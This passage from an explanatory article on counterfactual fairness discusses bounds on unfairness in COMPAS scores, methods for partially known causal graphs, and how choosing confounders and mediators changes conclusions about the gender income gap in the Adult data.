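For age and sex, most of the intervals are too wide to be very useful. The direct effect of age could account for anywhere from almost none to almost half of all decisions, and the spurious effects could be positive or negative. The bounds are also wide for narrower groups, which are closer to the individual level at which counterfactual fairness is defined. For women charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two earlier offences, being male would have raised the chance of a high score by between 8 and 47 percentage points.

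The interval for race is only 4 points wide because the graph has no path from race to the score. The whole recorded gap of 25.4 points must therefore be spurious, and the interval only adds sampling error to it. For the same reason, COMPAS counts as counterfactually fair with respect to race. An analyst who thinks that police and courts treat Black people more harshly would draw an arrow from race to prior offences, as Rho and colleagues do in their introductory example. With that graph, the result could be quite different. The researchers argue that the spurious effect should still count as unfair, since nobody knows everything that causes it.

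The intervals also depend on how the algorithm samples. A 95 percent interval leaves out the most extreme 5 percent of the sampled models, some of which may fit the data as well as the rest.

### When only part of the graph is known

Causal discovery algorithms usually return a set of graphs that fit the data equally well. Some arrows point the same way in all of them, but others vary. For example, if sex is linked to education and education to income, independence tests alone cannot show whether the chain runs from sex to income or from income to sex.

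Zuo, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, sort variables by whether the protected attribute affects them in all, some or none of the candidate causal graphs. A cautious lender can train a model only on variables that the protected attribute affects in none of the graphs, which makes the predictions counterfactually fair if the true graph is among the candidates. Zuo and colleagues also offer a relaxed version that adds the variables affected in only some graphs, which makes predictions more accurate but may make them unfair.

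The doubt disappears if nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute. Any arrow connected to sex must then point away from it, so sex affects education. If income affected education too, education would have two causes with no link between them, which would leave a recognisable pattern in the data. Without that pattern, education must affect income. The same reasoning extends along longer chains, and Zuo and colleagues prove that every variable is then either definitely affected by the attribute or definitely not. The lender can therefore select the same features he would if he knew the whole graph.

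The result applies only to choosing features. To compute what a woman would have earned, the lender still has to know how her features affect each other. Zuo and colleagues also assume no hidden common causes and no selection bias. If women apply for loans at younger ages than men, the algorithm will find a link between sex and age. Because the algorithm is set up so that nothing can cause sex, its graph will show sex affecting age, and the lender will discard a feature he could have used.

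In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, Su, Tan and colleagues (2026) keep the variables that a protected attribute such as sex might affect, rather than discarding them all, and calculate bounds on the resulting unfairness. The bounds depend on which variables the attribute affects, so a computer does not have to examine every possible graph. In their illustration, three cases cover eight graphs. The computer can also find the affected variables from the part of the graph around the attribute, with some further independence tests. But Su and colleagues warn that one reversed arrow can misclassify a variable, and the bounds may then exclude the true value.

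For other methods, the analyst needs to specify only each variable's role. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) requires a list of the mediators but not the arrows between them. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, use the similar standard fairness model, which divides the other variables into mediators and confounders and assumes no hidden confounding between the groups of variables.

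Choosing which variables to treat as confounders and which as mediators can matter as much as drawing the arrows. Berarducci and colleagues analysed the income gap between men and women in the Adult data twice. They first treated education as a confounder and working hours as a mediator. Women were 19 percentage points more likely to have a low income, and the direct effect of sex accounted for about 16 of those points. They then used family relationship and native country as confounders, and working hours and occupation as mediators. This time the total effect of sex was half a point out of a gap of 17, and they concluded that there was no substantial discrimination.

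Neither set of roles is convincing. Education does not influence anyone's sex, and sex may well influence education, which would make education a mediator. The relationship variable is a worse problem because its categories include "husband" and "wife". Holding it fixed means comparing male husbands with female husbands, and the files contain almost no female husbands.
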